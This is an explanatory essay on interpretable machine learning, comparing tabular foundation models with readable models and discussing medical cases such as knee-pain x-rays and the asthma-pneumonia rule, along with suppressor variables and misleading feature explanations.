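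The study also used at most 1,600 training rows from each dataset, so its results may not carry over to large ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) used 55 datasets of 645 to 109,099 rows without that limit, and TabICL averaged 83.33% against CatBoost's 81.47%. The lead over boosted trees is a little smaller there, but it doesn't depend on limiting the training rows.

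### Making the last step readable

A developer might hope to keep a foundation model's accuracy and make only part of it interpretable. Miftachov and colleagues did this with a method called KernelICL. It uses TabICL to turn each row of the table into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that rows the network treats as similar end up close together. It then predicts with a weighted average of known outcomes:

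ŷ = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_n y_n

Here y_i is the outcome of training case i, coded 0 or 1, and w_i is the case's weight, which increases with the similarity between its embedding and the new case's. The weights add up to one. If three past patients had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two developed the disease, the predicted risk would be 80%.

KernelICL averaged 82.88% accuracy on the 55 datasets, less than 0.2 points below a single TabICL model (83.05%). TabICL's default setting, which averages many runs, scored 83.33%. The fairest comparison is with a version that had the same extra training but kept an ordinary neural network as its last step. That version scored 82.91%, so the readable last step lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points.

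KernelICL, though, shows only the weight on each training case. It does not show why the network treats two cases as similar, or whether a higher income would raise or lower the prediction. The method would work just as well if all the columns had names like x12. So it is not an example of interpretable features, and its small loss of accuracy is not evidence of how much accuracy is lost by using them.

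Even the weights can be hard to use. In the version that scored 82.88%, the weight was spread as widely as if about 29% of the training cases had shared it equally. With 5,000 training cases, that is around 1,440 cases to look through. A version that uses only the five most similar cases is easy to check, but its accuracy was 81.28%, slightly below CatBoost's. Most of the accuracy loss comes from making the explanation short enough to read.

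Eisenberg and colleagues go further and give weights to features. Their method, TICL³, fits one linear formula to the foundation model's predictions across the whole dataset. For each new case, it then uses the foundation model to find the 400 most similar training cases and fits a linear correction to them. Adding the two sets of weights gives a single formula for that case, which shows exactly how much each feature contributes to the score. TICL³ trailed TabICLv2 by 1.1 points on average and beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 comparisons.

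But the formula doesn't account for everything behind the prediction. On ten datasets, the shared formula alone was 76.1% accurate, and adding the local corrections raised this to 89.9%. The corrections depend on which cases the foundation model picked out as similar, which the feature contributions don't describe. A feature can have a weight of zero in the formula and still affect the prediction by changing which cases are picked. The problem is obvious in a faster variant, which was within 0.3 points of the main version on every collection. In a separate test on real data, 44% of its explanations gave every feature a contribution of zero.

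### Should doctors accept less accurate models?

The debate over whether to accept lower accuracy is most active in medicine. The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that proven reliability matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. On London's view, if careful testing shows that a black-box model predicts better than a readable one, insisting on the readable one could harm patients for the sake of understanding that medicine often does without.

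A gap of 3.5 percentage points would mean 35 more wrong predictions for every 1,000 patients, although 3.5 is an average across datasets on many subjects, and a medical dataset could have a much larger gap or none. The interpretable model would need a substantial benefit to make up for this, and one possibility is that doctors who can follow it will notice some of its mistakes. Suppose the black-box model is wrong about 130 of the 1,000 patients and the interpretable model about 165. If doctors correct 50 of those 165 mistakes and wrongly overrule 10 correct predictions, 125 errors remain, and the less accurate model leads to slightly better decisions. This assumes that doctors make almost no useful corrections to the black-box model.

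There is reason to doubt that people really make such corrections. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) measured how well people understood models in two areas of public policy. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but people understood the interpretable models no better than the black-box ones. If the same is true of doctors, an interpretable model would have to be as accurate as the alternatives to justify using it.

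The aspirin comparison is weak in one respect, because aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a predictive model may rely on local habits, such as which patients get a blood test or how staff code a diagnosis. Good results in one hospital may not carry over to another, or to the same hospital a few years later. A doctor or developer who can read the model has some chance of spotting this reliance before patients are harmed. But tests by Billa and colleagues suggest that reading a model is no substitute for retesting it, since some very readable models performed badly when the data changed, so London's demand for proof applies to interpretable models too.

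Rudin answers that doctors usually don't have to choose, because someone who looks hard enough can find an interpretable model that is just as accurate. The comparison with CatBoost supports her, but the one with TabICLv2 counts against her, at least for an untuned EBM on fixed columns. She could reply that these benchmarks didn't let anyone improve the columns, which is a serious objection given how much better features helped in her New York project. But a developer could give the better columns to the foundation model too, and these benchmarks don't include a test where both models use them.

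She and her co-authors suggest running several standard algorithms and looking for an interpretable model if these perform about equally well. That advice still holds, but a developer should now include a tabular foundation model among the algorithms. If it does no better than an EBM on the hospital's own data, choosing the EBM loses no accuracy. If it does much better, the developer can first look for a missing feature, as with the monks problem, and only then ask whether the loss is acceptable.

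Whether a loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on which errors the model makes as well as how many. The benchmark figures treat a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, though few doctors would. A less accurate interpretable model could be safer if its extra errors were mostly false alarms that a cheap second test would catch.

Thomas Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a position between London's and Rudin's. He doubts that very simple models are good enough for medicine, but he defends deep models with interpretable parts. The accuracy figures fit this view. Plain logistic regression was far behind on most of the collections, though poor coding of the categories explains some of the gap. KernelICL and TICL³, which have the structure Grote favours but are not medical systems, stayed close to the foundation models they were built on.

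It is unclear how much a doctor learns from the interpretable part of a model. Miftachov and colleagues tested the five-case version of KernelICL on a diabetes dataset. It classified 75.3% of 154 test patients correctly, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary method that also uses the five nearest cases but measures similarity on the original columns. The cases it chose were especially close to the new patient in blood glucose and body mass index, which medical research has identified as major risk factors. A doctor could look at those five patients and judge whether they were a sensible comparison. But the method reports only who the patients are and how their cases turned out, so the doctor would have to work out from the patients themselves that glucose and body mass index had mattered.

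## What is missed when a model may use only features that make sense to people?

In the diabetes example, KernelICL picked out patients who resembled the new one in risk factors doctors already knew. But a model might also rely on a pattern that nobody has identified. If people choose only features that make sense to them, the model cannot use such a pattern because no column records it.

The model may then predict less well, which the proof about simplified features shows is possible. People also lose the chance to learn that the pattern exists, and they can't tell from the model's test score that they have missed it.

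A developer who allows only readable features can still learn new facts about those features. For example, the curve that an explainable boosting machine learns for age may bend where no doctor expected it to. But the developer can't learn about a quantity that nobody has named. Such quantities are more likely to turn up in images and other raw data, which hold far more detail than anyone has listed. The x-rays in the study below had about a million pixels each, and radiologists had graded 19 findings on them.

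### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

Osteoarthritis of the knee affects roughly one in ten Americans over 60. Radiologists usually describe its severity with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4 and reflects visible damage such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Doctors can reason about the grade and see why it should relate to pain. Kellgren and Lawrence developed it decades ago in white British populations.

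Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress or social isolation, or from damage inside the knee that the grade doesn't reflect. The source affects treatment, because surgery and physical therapy can only help with causes inside the knee.

In 2021, a team of American researchers tested these explanations with x-rays from 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict how much pain each patient reported from the x-ray alone. A network trained to predict the radiologists' grade instead would have missed whatever the grade leaves out.

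The researchers then tested the network on 1,295 patients whose x-rays it had not seen during training. Patients had rated their pain on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower numbers mean worse pain. To find out how much of the racial gap each measure of severity accounts for, the team fitted the formula

pain score = a + b × group + c × severity

Here "group" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, so b is the average difference in pain between the groups at the same severity. If adding severity to the formula moves b towards zero, severity accounts for part of the gap. The researchers repeated the calculation for patients with incomes under $50,000 and for patients without a college degree.

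| Gap in pain score | No measure of severity | With the radiologists' grade | With the network's score | Share the grade accounts for | Share the network's score accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Education | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

For race, the 95% confidence intervals were 3–16% for the grade and 33–56% for the network's score, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

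The network's score is finer than the five-level grade, but that explains only a small part of its advantage. When the researchers cut the score into five levels of the same sizes as the grade's, it still predicted 15% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade and 16% for the uncut score. The two five-level scales agreed on only 49% of knees, so the network was ranking patients differently.

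The model might also have inferred a patient's race from the image and predicted more pain for Black patients. The team checked this by comparing patients of the same race, income group and education. Each extra point of predicted pain went with 0.83 extra points of reported pain, only slightly less than the 0.94 without these controls.

Finally, the network might have reweighted findings that radiologists already grade. The 19 findings explained 73% of the variation in its score, and allowing for them did not weaken the score's link to pain. This is good evidence that the network detected something new, but radiologists had graded most of the findings only in people who developed clear osteoarthritis during the study, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. Some of the apparently new signal could therefore be ordinary early damage that nobody had graded. On the other hand, magnetic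 resonance imaging shows more of the knee than an x-ray does, and among the 22% of observations that had such a scan, radiologists' readings of it accounted for 2% of the racial gap, compared with 52% for the network's score.

The difference could affect who gets surgery. The researchers simulated a rule under which a knee is considered for replacement if its pain and damage are both severe. Using the network's score instead of the grade to define severe damage would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualify from 11% to 22%. The study did not follow patients to see whether the additional operations would help them.

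More than half of the racial gap and 84% of the overall variation in pain remain unexplained. The unexplained part may come from outside the knee or from damage that does not appear on an x-ray. The researchers also could not say which features of the knee the network was using. They made heatmaps by blanking out one patch of the image at a time and recording how much the prediction changed. These showed only which areas mattered, and in the published example those areas lay around the joint.

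The researchers drew on human knowledge in training by having the network predict the 19 graded findings alongside pain. This was meant to steer it towards medically relevant parts of the image, but the network could still use other features. Other researchers have tried a stricter design on knee x-rays, in which the model predicts named findings first and then predicts the target only from those. That design is meant to exclude the kind of signal that this network found.

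### From a machine's feature to a human one

The knee study ended before anyone could name the new feature. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, went further in a study of American judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. They trained a neural network to predict the judges' decisions using only the pixels of each defendant's mugshot. The network accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the decisions.

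To find out what the network had learned, the researchers used a second network that generates realistic faces. They gradually changed a face to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail, then showed people pairs of these faces and asked them to describe the difference. Many said one face looked better groomed. The researchers accounted for grooming and repeated the procedure, and this time the answer was that one face was fuller or heavier. Judges were less likely to jail defendants who looked well groomed or heavy-faced.

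A description of artificial faces might not apply to real ones, so the researchers had other people rate the actual mugshots for both qualities. The ratings helped predict the judges' decisions even after allowing for race and other characteristics identified in earlier research. Anyone could then test the claim by rating new photographs, without using the network.

A model limited to charges, age and criminal record could not have led to this result, because nobody would have thought to include grooming. The discovery is about judges, though, and is hardly a reason for a court to use grooming in its own predictions. People can benefit from letting a model search for unfamiliar features even if they would not want to base decisions on them.

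### Patterns that people cannot recognise

People could name the feature in the mugshot study because they could see the difference once the images exaggerated it. Some predictive patterns may be much harder to see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made an influential case for this using adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier get them wrong. They proposed that the alterations change patterns that people cannot perceive but that do predict the right answer, whereas earlier researchers had mostly treated such errors as flaws in the classifier.

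They defined these patterns for a task with two classes, coded y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns each image x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to point to the correct class. It is also robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has changed every image in the most damaging way allowed.

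Suppose two features both have an average of 0.5. An attacker can shift the first by at most 0.1, so its average stays at 0.4 or higher and the feature is robust. The second is a faint texture that invisible changes to the pixels can shift by 0.8, so its average can fall to −0.3. It then points to the wrong class on average, even though it works well on unaltered images.

To test whether such fragile features are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which they were the only helpful clue:

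1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and picked another class, say "cat".
2. They changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier called the photograph a cat. A person would still see a dog.
3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat" and did the same for the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new classifier on the altered photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

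The whole training set looks mislabelled, yet the new classifiers did far better than guessing. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on a reduced version of the larger ImageNet.

| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

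In the version in the last row, every dog might be labelled "cat" and every cat "ship". A classifier that relied on visible shapes would learn to call dogs "cats", and would then do worse than guessing on the ordinary photographs. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from patterns that people don't see.

In a separate experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to isolate the patterns that people recognise. They started with a classifier that had been through adversarial training, which teaches it to withstand small alterations. For each training photograph, they adjusted an unrelated photograph until the two produced nearly the same activity inside that classifier. The adjusted photographs kept mainly the features the robust classifier used. They repeated this with an ordinary classifier to get a set with mainly fragile features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues,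 2023) lists the original scores on CIFAR-10 as 0.854 for the robust set and 0.823 for the fragile one, so the patterns that look like noise to people were almost as useful.

Ilyas and colleagues argued that as long as a model relies on fragile features, no explanation of it can both make sense to people and be faithful to the model. A method that highlights only recognisable shapes hides part of what produces the prediction. They thought developers would have to build human preferences into training instead of adding them afterwards.

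Later work suggests that these patterns are less of a hidden source of knowledge than they seemed. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features respond to small patterns closely linked to patterns people recognise, so they may be more interpretable than they look. Others respond to artefacts of the dataset.

Li and colleagues tested whether the fragile patterns stay useful under other training methods. They used three methods that learn from images without labels: one matches different versions of the same image, another fills in hidden patches, and the third removes added noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to test what information the network's internal activity contained. They then divided the probe's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest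 ratio across these methods and ordinary labelled training was 0.791 for the recognisable patterns and 0.307 for the fragile ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with more classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134.

They concluded that the fragile patterns are closer to shortcuts that suit one way of training than to real features of the objects. The 2019 results still hold, since the patterns did help to classify untouched photographs, and a developer who excluded them could still lose accuracy on a benchmark. But someone hoping to learn about dogs or cats would probably lose little, because a real property of the animals should help in more than one kind of training.

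### When an unfamiliar feature is only a shortcut

Defenders of interpretable features see excluding unfamiliar patterns as a benefit. According to MIT's lecture, interpretable features limit a model to information that people know to be relevant, so it is less likely to use spurious correlations (statistical links that hold in the training data but fail when conditions change).

The lecture also cites Ilyas and colleagues for the claim that interpretability leads to fewer adversarial examples. The evidence for this is weaker than it once seemed, because classifiers that had learned only from the recognisable patterns showed little resistance when Li and colleagues used a stronger attack.

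The warning about spurious correlations has better support. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many groups trained networks to detect the disease from chest x-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021) examined such models and found that many were accurate for the wrong reasons. As Grote recounts in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), these models relied on text markers, the edges of the image and the position of patients' shoulders instead of signs of disease. A model restricted to named findings in the lungs could not have used any of these, provided it detected those findings correctly.

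*SHORTKIT-ML* lists similar cases. Some models detected a collapsed lung from the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it, so they would be least useful for undiagnosed patients. In one hip-fracture dataset, the identity of the scanner predicted the labels perfectly.

Readable names would not have prevented these errors. "Chest drain present" and "scanner number" are easy to understand, and a developer could put either in a table without noticing the problem. Someone has to ask why a feature should be related to the target and reject it if there is no good answer. That judgement can also be wrong. The child-welfare screeners whom Zytek and colleagues worked with distrusted features about families receiving food aid because they saw no connection to the risk of abuse. They may have been right, or about to reject useful information. A rule that excludes every feature without an obvious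 explanation would remove the text markers from a Covid-19 detector, but also the unexplained signal in the knee x-rays.

### Testing at other sites

Data from another hospital can help separate the two cases. Suppose hospital A has equal numbers of patients with and without Covid-19, and a text marker appears on 90% of the x-rays from infected patients and 10% of the others. A model that uses only the marker is right 90% of the time, while one that uses lung damage is right 80% of the time. If the developer tests both on x-rays held back from hospital A, the marker model scores higher because those x-rays carry the same markers.

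At hospital B, staff put the marker on half of the x-rays from each group, so the marker model is right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The model that uses the lungs should still be right about 80% of the time if the disease looks the same at hospital B. A large drop in accuracy at hospital B therefore suggests that the original score depended on local habits.

*There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* describes medical systems that get misleadingly high scores but fail badly where a text label is no longer linked to the disease. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* reports that pneumonia detectors have also performed very differently from one hospital system to another.

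The knee researchers ran a test of this kind. Their x-rays came from five recruitment sites, so they trained the network on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each site had been left out once. On average, the network predicted 13% of the variation in pain at the new site, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. It accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. The network therefore probably did not depend on one site's equipment or routines.

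However, a model that relies on a spurious correlation can pass the test if the correlation holds everywhere. If hospital C uses the text marker the same way as hospital A, the marker model will still be right 90% of the time. Chest drains are a more serious example, because doctors in many hospitals use them to treat collapsed lungs. The five knee sites belonged to one study, so they may have shared practices that other clinics lack, and the researchers called for tests in independent populations.

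A real discovery can also fail when it is tested at another hospital. Grote points out that hospitals label data differently, treat different patients and use different cameras, any of which can make a model malfunction. The knee study suggests that the mix of patients matters. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, down from an average of 4.9 times with equally large but diverse training sets. A pattern that matters mainly for one group may look weak at a site with few patients from that group, and someone who tested it only there might dismiss it.

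Sometimes no suitable second site is available. Medical datasets tend to be small, and privacy rules make them hard to share. Grote adds that the data usually contain too many possible confounders to remove them all beforehand.

Researchers can instead test for particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one suspected shortcut, such as the sharpness of an image. If such a network can tell a dataset's Covid-19 x-rays from the rest, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* checks whether a model's unfairness correlates with how strongly the model encodes a sensitive attribute.

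The knee researchers tested whether many other factors, including site, age, sex, body mass index and previous injuries, could explain the network's success. Adjusting for all of them reduced the pain associated with each extra predicted point from 0.94 to 0.77, so they explain some of that success but not most of it.

None of these checks can rule out a shortcut that nobody has thought of, so it helps to identify the feature itself. If radiologists could work out what the network detects in painful knees, they could grade it in new patients without the network and follow those patients to see whether treating the damage relieves the pain.

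## Can the weight of a simple feature be taken at face value?

Suppose radiologists did name what the network detects in painful knees, and then used it in a weighted formula alongside age and body mass index. Both the features and the model would be readable, but the weights could still mislead readers, even if the formula predicted well and nobody made a mistake in fitting it. A large weight does not always mean that a feature has a lot to do with pain, a weight near zero does not always mean that it has little, and a minus sign does not always mean that it protects against pain.

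### A large weight on an uninformative feature

Imagine a model that predicts how tall people are without shoes. Its inputs are x₁, their height in shoes, and x₂, the thickness of their soles. If y is the true height and d is the sole thickness, then

x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d, so y = x₁ − x₂

A linear model will therefore give x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of −1. Someone who is 170 cm tall and wears 3 cm soles measures 173 cm in shoes, and the model computes 173 − 3 = 170. If tall and short people wear the same kinds of shoes, sole thickness alone doesn't help predict height, yet its weight is as large in magnitude as the weight on height in shoes. The minus sign means only that among people with the same height in shoes, those with thicker soles are shorter, but a reader might wrongly conclude that people with thick soles tend to be short.

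Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used the same equations in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to warn brain researchers, who often treat a classifier's weights as a map of the regions involved in a task. In their version, one channel picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

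In their second example, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class the model must predict, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear combination reaches 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, partly because the second channel varies much less. Their figures imply that if both channels had the same spread, the second channel's weight would be a little under half of the first's, which is still large for a channel that carries no information about the class.

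Suppressors can easily occur in ordinary tabular data. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual. Age then gets a weight even though the disease is equally common at all ages. They argue that linear formulas and additive models, two standard examples of interpretable models, have this problem just as LIME and SHAP do. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested popular explanation methods on artificial data with known answers, and many of them did poorly when suppressors were present.

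Whether this is a fault depends on what "important" means. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) tentatively counts a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the target, which rules out sole thickness. But deleting sole thickness would make the height model's predictions worse. The weight is a good guide to which measurements to keep collecting, but a bad guide to what tall people have in common. The examples don't show how often suppressors get large weights in real data.

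For linear models there is a fairly simple remedy. Instead of the weight, Haufe and colleagues report how strongly each feature varies together with the model's output ŷ:

a_j = Cov(x_j, ŷ)

In the height example, ŷ equals y. The value for sole thickness is Cov(d, y) = 0, and the value for height in shoes is the variance of y, so only the informative feature has a nonzero value. In tests on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each and a known signal location, the weights of three kinds of logistic regression had correlations of 0.44 to 0.76 with the true pattern, while the converted values had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. One of the three was a sparse version that sets many weights to zero, so even a short formula can have misleading weights.

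However, this method looks at features one at a time. If the target depends on whether two attributes match, as in the monks problem, each attribute may have zero covariance even though the pair determines the answer. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea to such cases by working in the neighbourhood of a single prediction. In its worked example, the new method gives a suppressor zero importance, while LIME and similar methods generally don't. The converted values also can't replace the weights, because nobody can calculate a prediction from them.

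### Features that trade places

Weights can also mislead when two features carry almost the same information. Suppose a teacher predicts final exam scores from two practice tests, A and B, and records every score as points above or below the class average. Ann scored +10 on both tests and on the final, and Ben scored −10 on all three. Cal scored +1 on A and −1 on B, and Dee scored −1 on A and +1 on B. The correlation between the two tests is 0.98.

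The table shows the best-fitting weights for four possible sets of results, which differ only in Cal's and Dee's final scores.

| Cal's final | Dee's final | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| +3 | −3 | 2 | −1 |

A few points' difference for two students determines whether the weight is split between the tests or falls entirely on A or B. In the second row, B looks irrelevant, though it predicts the final almost as well as A. In the last row, a good score on B seems to lower the final, although B's correlation with the final is 0.92. But all four formulas make the same prediction for any student who did equally well on both tests. A student at +8 on both gets a prediction of +8, for example, so accuracy on held-out students would hardly reveal the problem.

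*Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* (Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues, 2017) lists noise and high correlations between measurements among the reasons the weights of brain classifiers are hard to interpret. A table with hundreds of columns, like the one in the child-welfare project, may contain many pairs of highly correlated columns.

Refitting the model can expose this instability. The developer randomly resamples the rows of the training data, so that some appear more than once and others are left out, then refits the model, and does this many times. If the weight on A is 1 in one fit and 0 in the next, nobody should draw conclusions from either value. The developer could then replace the two tests with their average. The average gets a weight of exactly 1 in all four rows of the table, so a composite feature can have a more trustworthy weight than its parts.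 However, the model can then no longer use any real difference between the tests.

Refitting doesn't reveal suppressors, though. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, one corner of the grid of channels contained noise but no signal. Logistic regression repeatedly gave that corner large weights, and a significance test would have confirmed that they were not zero. Sole thickness would likewise get a weight of −1 in every sample of people. A stable weight doesn't depend much on which cases the developer happened to collect, but readers may still misinterpret it.

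### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large medical project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system, which learned readable rules, produced one stating that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

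The rule accurately summarized the records. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that their death rate was lower than the general population's.

Some invented numbers show why the rule was dangerous. Suppose 11% of all the patients died, but only 5% of those with asthma, whose risk would have been 20% at home. A model trained on the records correctly predicts a 5% risk for a patient with asthma, as long as the hospital keeps sending such patients to intensive care. If the hospital uses the prediction to send them home, their risk rises to 20%. A weight fitted to past records can be very accurate for predicting what happens under the usual care, but a poor guide to what would happen under different care, which is what the hospital needs to know.

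The same confusion can affect advice based on a model. Haufe and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that changing an input may change the prediction without changing the real-world outcome. Treating a symptom of a genetic condition, for instance, could improve a patient's predicted health without affecting the condition itself.

The project's leaders decided against the neural networks. They could have corrected the asthma problem, for example by removing that column, but they had no way of knowing what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received more intensive care and so appeared to be at low risk. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma but let them change the weight by hand. People could find the error because the model was readable, although its readable features had not prevented it.

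Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model that included some pairs of features to 14,199 of the patients. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so in this case the interpretable model was the most accurate. It again assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive treatment.

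Refitting the model 100 times on different samples of the records produced error bars for its graphs. These help a reader discount an uncertain bump in the curve for age, but they can't show that the weight for asthma is misleading, because every sample includes asthma patients whom intensive care had saved.

Some values in the data also didn't mean what they seemed to. The recorded heart rate was 0 for 91% of the patients, because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A reader who saw only the feature's name would have no reason to suspect this, but the graph of the feature's effect looked odd enough that the researchers checked the data.

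Editing a weight is also difficult. Setting the asthma term to zero treats patients with asthma as having average risk, but without intensive care their risk is higher than average. An expert could set the term above zero, but would have to choose the number with little help from the records, because few patients with asthma went without the extra care. The model also includes wheezing and chronic lung disease. If these share some of asthma's weight, as the practice tests shared theirs, correcting the asthma term alone leaves part of the error in place.

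Doctors caught the asthma rule because it contradicted what they already knew. They might have missed an equally misleading weight that matched their expectations. Experiments can measure how often readers notice such errors.

### What composites and bins can hide

An explanation can also mislead if it replaces the model's own features with simpler ones. Zytek and colleagues imagine a developer whose model predicts whether offenders will commit another crime and raises the risk score of black defendants. In the explanation, the developer hides race inside "socioeconomic factors".

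Suppose the score is a sum of contributions, and two defendants differ only in race.

| Contribution to the risk score | Black defendant | White defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Race | +2.0 | 0 |
| Employment | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Housing | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| "Socioeconomic factors" (the total) | +0.2 | −1.8 |

The black defendant sees a composite that hardly matters, because a large penalty for race nearly cancels the credit for having a job and a home. Someone who compared the two explanations would see a difference but might attribute it to money or employment. A developer could also hide the effect of race unintentionally, by grouping columns to keep a screen tidy.

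A common check on an explanation is whether its contributions add up to the model's score. This explanation would pass because the composite is the exact total of its parts. An auditor with access to the model could run a better check by changing only the race entry, which would move the score by 2.0.

The obvious remedy is to report what each composite contains and how much each part contributes. In Zytek and colleagues' terms, that makes the composite trackable and, if the report includes the formula, simulatable. But it also brings back the long list that the composite was meant to shorten, and even a full list can be misread. Haufe and colleagues note that a model may put weight on a protected attribute such as race only to remove its influence on another feature. For example, if a hiring test underrates one group by five points, a model can add five points for members of that group to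 make its predictions independent of group membership. An auditor who saw only the weight might conclude that the model is discriminatory, but deleting the attribute would make its predictions less fair.

Bins can also hide patterns. In the pneumonia model, risk was high for very slow heart rates, from 10 to 30, and for very fast ones, above 125. An explanation that divided heart rate into "120 or below" and "above 120" would group very slow heart rates with normal ones. If the lower bin held 990 patients with a 10% risk and ten with a 50% risk, its average would be 10.4%, and the explanation wouldn't show the higher risk that the model still assigns to those ten.

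Zytek and colleagues recommend choosing bins by meaning, such as "infant", "toddler" and "teenager" for a child's age, instead of making them equally wide. The child-welfare screeners relied on these age groups. But the boundaries follow child development, and the model's predictions may change at other ages. A developer can check by comparing the predictions for all cases in one bin that match on every other feature shown. If those predictions vary widely, the explanation is leaving out something that matters.

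*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) notes that additive models usually divide continuous features into bins, so each curve is really a series of steps. A graph of these steps matches the model exactly. But if the predicted risk jumps at age 65, the jump may only reflect where the algorithm placed a bin boundary, so a reader shouldn't assume that people's actual risk changes suddenly at that age.

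### Explanations that signal the answer

Some methods choose a few important features separately for each case. For a patient, the explanation might be three test results out of fifty. To do this quickly, methods such as L2X and INVASE train two networks together:

1. The selector sees all the features of a case and chooses a few.
2. The other features are hidden, and the predictor sees only the chosen ones.
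3. The predictor guesses the target.
4. Training adjusts both networks so that the guesses are as accurate as possible, while limiting how many features the selector may choose.

Jethani and colleagues found that accurate guesses don't guarantee that the chosen features contain the information needed for the prediction, because the choice itself can carry the answer. Suppose the task is to recognise handwritten digits. The selector sees the whole image and can work out that it shows a 3. If it picks the fourth pixel in the top row for every 3 and the fifth for every 4, the predictor can learn to name the digit from the pixel's position, without using its brightness.

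They proved that when this kind of training penalizes each feature chosen, the best solution selects at most one feature per case, provided that the features determine the target exactly and there are at least as many features as classes. Something close to this happened on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per image, compared with 97.8% for a network given all 784.

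To test such explanations, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate predictor, called EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel had a 50% chance of being hidden. Because the hiding was random, there was no code to learn. Given the pixels that L2X had chosen, EVAL-X was 11.4% accurate, about the same as guessing among ten digits. That may be a little low, because random hiding almost never leaves just one pixel visible, but no single pixel could identify 96% of handwritten digits. L2X's accuracy also fell on chest x-rays, from 75.0% to 54.0%, where about half the images showed an enlarged heart.

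Selectors can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. Heart imaging may be the best guide to a patient's risk if troponin is abnormal, and a chest x-ray may be more useful if it is normal. A selector can pass on only the heart scan in the first case and only the x-ray in the second. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which test it received, so troponin affects every case but never appears in the explanation. On three artificial datasets with a feature of this kind, L2X selected that feature in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%.

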